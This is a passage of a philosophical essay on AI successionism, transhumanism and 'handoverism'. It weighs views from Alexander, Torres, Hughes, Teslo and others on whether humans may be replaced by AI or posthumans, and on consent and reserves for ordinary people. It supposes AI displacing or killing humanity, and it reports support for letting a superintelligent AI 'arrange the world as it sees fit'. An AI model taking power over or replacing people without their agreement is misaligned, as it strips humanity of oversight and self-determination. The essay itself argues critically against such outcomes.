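Alexander admits he would still object even if the successors had all these traits. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, have hopes of their own and are more advanced than we are, but he thinks even Page would want us to fight back. Alexander does not consider this a prejudice in favour of our species, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists. He appeals to rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it did not want to replace us by force.

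This explains what is wrong with an invasion. In Alexander's happier story, humans may die out anyway, possibly because people enjoy robot partners more than human ones, but nobody violates anyone's rights. A reader who still finds that ending sad must value humanity itself, as well as the rights of the people in it.

Alexander also doubts that people could avoid replacement by merging with AI. Surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to, and fully connecting a brain to an AI would require so much rewiring that the brain might no longer be yours. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects that by the time we could merge with AI, merging would likewise no longer help us keep up.

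James Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, would dispute part of this, since he counts cochlear implants among the technologies that have already changed what human bodies can do. But those implants restore a normal ability, while a merger would have to keep pace with a rapidly improving machine. If Alexander is right, people could easily be replaced before they grew into planet-sized minds. Those who hoped to become such minds would then have good reason to want AI development to slow down.

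### Whether transhumanists want the same ending

Many transhumanists dislike successionism, but Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the two positions differ less than they seem to. Successionists want separately built AIs to displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island", while transhumanists want the new beings to be transformed versions of ourselves. In Torres's view, both groups want something else to supersede our biological species, and they disagree about which kind of extinction is best.

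Torres accepts that someone could want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace humanity, and calls this the coexistence view. But Torres argues that coexistence would not last. Once posthumans ran the world, ordinary humans would be useless to them and would still consume resources, so posthumans would have little reason to keep us.

Hughes, one of four transhumanists whom Agar set out to refute in a 2010 book, gives the most direct answer. After fifteen years of disagreement, he now thinks Agar's argument works against alien machine minds and the people who welcome them, but not against the gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings. A woman who gets a brain implant to treat dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, "is still someone's daughter", and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhancement also reaches people one at a time, through medical systems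 that a democracy can regulate and make available to everyone.

This argument works quite well against Torres's prediction for the early stages. Usefulness isn't why the woman keeps her elderly mother around. Most societies spend a lot of money on people who will never work again, and hardly anyone regards them as obstacles. Torres assumes that posthumans would value us only for what we could do for them. That might be true of an AI that had never loved anyone, but it is much less likely to be true of someone's granddaughter.

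Torres's prediction is harder to dismiss after many more steps. People who love their mothers do not automatically love the remote cousins of their ancestors, and a mind 82 doublings from ours may have only very weak links to anyone who was human. Agar also points out that a gradual change can still be worth resisting.

Hughes would also admit new beings to our moral and political community if they were prepared to live with us "in rough equality and under mutually intelligible moral codes". He thinks machines are less likely to qualify than enhanced humans or animals, because possible machine minds vary far more than the minds mammals have evolved. But a planet-sized mind could hardly be even roughly our equal, whether it began as a woman with a brain implant or as a company's product. A modest and sympathetic AI might qualify. Hughes's standard therefore supports the first few enhancements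 but doesn't particularly favor the planet-sized minds they might lead to.

He could say that voters would decide at every stage whether to go on, but the electorate would be changing too. By the twentieth doubling, unenhanced people might be a small minority, and the enhanced majority could vote to put their land to other uses.

Torres uses the word "pro-extinctionist" for supporters of very different events. If everyone chose to become posthuman and survived the change, the human species would be gone but nobody would have died. The species would also be gone if an AI killed eight billion people. Using one label for supporters of both draws attention to a real similarity, the disappearance of people like us, but obscures whether anyone was killed. If transhumanists sincerely expect humans to live on beside posthumans, they may be naive, but that doesn't mean they want us to disappear.

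The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković makes a similar complaint about "The Revolt Against Humanity", a 2023 book in which the critic Adam Kirsch groups transhumanists with environmental thinkers who would welcome a world without people. Ćirković replies that "disappearing" should mean vanishing without trace, not changing into something that keeps human values and adds to them. He says most living transhumanists consider the extinction of ordinary humanity neither necessary nor desirable, and extinction is also the only outcome that rules out every later choice.

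He argues from biology that new forms of life need not eliminate old ones. Bacteria still flourished after more complex cells evolved, and lizards and birds did not vanish when mammals spread. These cases disprove any general law that new forms replace old ones, but old forms have often survived by living where the new ones didn't compete with them. Microbes that can't tolerate oxygen, for example, now live in places such as deep mud and animals' guts. Hughes mentions a less comforting precedent, the other human-like species "that our ancestors murdered and absorbed". Those species were close to us and wanted much the same land and food. A planet-sized mind might compete with us for the planet itself, though not for food.

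Samuel would like to reject successionism without insisting that people stay as they are. Hoel writes in The Intrinsic Perspective that keeping humanity human is the most ignored of our obvious long-term goals, and Pope Leo has said that we have a duty "to remain profoundly human". Samuel finds such answers inadequate because humans have always changed; even the shape of our jaws changed when we took up farming. She wants a humanism that helps us decide which changes to welcome and what we would like our species to become. Ćirković agrees that standing still is impossible, but concludes that the only real alternatives are transhumanism and antihumanism. Those two options leave out many positions, such as accepting cures for ageing but rejecting brains the size of moons, which Hughes's neighbours might do if he asked them.

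### Living beside a planet-sized mind

Some people would decline even a safe and free enhancement, and Agar feared that they would end up under a posthuman overclass. As Hughes summarises the argument, radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from ours, and their abilities would threaten our autonomy even if they meant us well. Hughes replies that billionaires are already such an overclass, because their money buys them surveillance, political power and control over information. If so, we have even more reason to worry about giving people like them the first large enhancements.

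One reply to Agar was that full moral status has a threshold, so nobody's rights increase with their intelligence. *The perils of post persons* gives a reason to doubt this. If a being's moral status depends on its interests, then beings with more or stronger interests may matter more than we do. Telepathy, a lifespan of hundreds of centuries or pleasures we can't imagine would probably be enough to set a new threshold above ours. A planet-sized mind might have all three, and could then be right to think that its needs came before ours whenever the two conflicted.

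Gizmodo's *Beyond the human race and human racism* responds to Fukuyama's worry about equality. According to the article, almost all the posthumans that people have proposed or imagined could communicate with us. Even a planet-sized mind could presumably set aside a small, slow part of itself to chat. But four-year-olds can talk to adults without being their equals, so being able to talk to posthumans wouldn't make us equal to them.

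The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo thinks we would lose something important even under a kind AI ruler. During three weeks in San Francisco, she heard many people describe rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes we could hope for. One of them, who was building such systems, told her he didn't prefer it but saw no other option. Teslo quotes Alexander as asking, about a godlike AI that we had found to be fully aligned with us, "why not just prompt it with 'please arrange the world as you see fit?'" She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes a November 2026 Axios report that AI executives were pushing back against the view that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios called this view common inside Anthropic, although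 the company's head, Dario Amodei, denies supporting any such handover.

Alexander would answer that the alternatives are worse. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes him as saying that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The risk of an early grave is a serious point, since a wise AI might prevent wars and plagues that we couldn't. But childhood is a strange objection to a ban, because people are much more like children when a wiser and kinder guardian makes all their important decisions than when they have to muddle through on their own.

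Humans living beside a planet-sized mind might be like a tenant whose landlord could evict her at any moment but never would. She is comfortable, but she probably hesitates to complain. Citizens of small countries with powerful neighbours live a bit like this now, and they are safer partly because several powers keep one another in check. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, argues that no single force can be trusted with authority over everyone, because people's wills conflict and a permanent peace would have permanent losers. By that reasoning, humans would be safer beside ten planet-sized minds that disagreed than beside one, provided the ten never fought over the Earth.

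### What it would cost to refuse

Nobody would need to force people to change if refusing made them poor. Suppose humans and posthumans start with equal shares of the world's wealth. The human economy grows by 2 per cent a year and the posthuman one by 20 per cent. After 50 years, the humans are 2.7 times as rich as they were, but their share of the total is

1.02⁵⁰ / (1.02⁵⁰ + 1.2⁵⁰) ≈ 0.03 per cent.

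Unenhanced people could buy more food and medicine than ever. But they could easily be outbid for anything in fixed supply, such as land, and would have very little say wherever influence depended on wealth. Parents deciding whether to enhance their children would know this, and many would give in for the children's sake. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" says in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that organisations today, whatever their original goal, end up "giving more of oneself" to the machine future, because those that do so succeed. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) expects AI to win an unchecked race simply by being a faster, smarter and cheaper alternative to people.

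The obvious protection would be to set aside a place where ordinary humans could live as they liked, with a legal claim to it that no amount of money could override. Posthumans could do this without giving up much. The Earth has only about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the solar system's planets and receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A Matrioshka brain would have to leave a gap for that light or supply it some other way. Torres's argument that we would be wasting valuable resources therefore looks weak if posthumans care about us even slightly, though if they don't care at all, they would have no reason to give up even this much for us.

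Such a reserve would be free only if people could leave it, and if children who grew up there learned enough about the outside to choose whether to stay. Brennan's Amish comparison is helpful, but the Amish live in a country governed by other humans, who share most of their needs and can understand why they want to be left alone. The safety of people on a human Earth would depend on posthuman neighbours who could break the agreement whenever they liked. Their best hope would be to make the agreement early, while humans still had some bargaining power, and to have several posthuman groups promise to enforce it.

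### Who would have to agree

A person who enlarges her own mind mainly needs her own consent, as long as she leaves everyone else enough room. Parents who enhance their children can't ask them first, but parents already make many decisions that shape a child for life. Replacement affects every human, and it would be very odd if the employees of a few companies could consent to it for everyone else.

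Torres writes that almost none of the 8.3 billion people on Earth want any form of digital posthumanity to take over. No survey has asked everyone, and in American polls more than half of people like some of what superhuman AI might bring. But people can want a cure for ageing without agreeing to be ruled, let alone replaced. Opinion is quite different among specialists. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Some supporters expect everyone else to agree once they understand what is on offer. They may be right, but then they should be willing to wait for that agreement.

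Aguirre thinks that humanity as a whole should decide, deliberately, whether to build more independent and powerful AI. It is less clear what would count as humanity agreeing. If 60 per cent voted for replacement, 3.3 billion people would lose their world against their will. If everyone had to agree, one person could block something the other 8.3 billion wanted. The majority needed surely depends on what happens to those who vote no. An ordinary majority might be enough to let others build minds out of Jupiter if those who objected could carry on much as before, on an Earth that was still theirs. If they would be pushed aside, even a 99 per cent majority would leave 83 million people with good reason to object.
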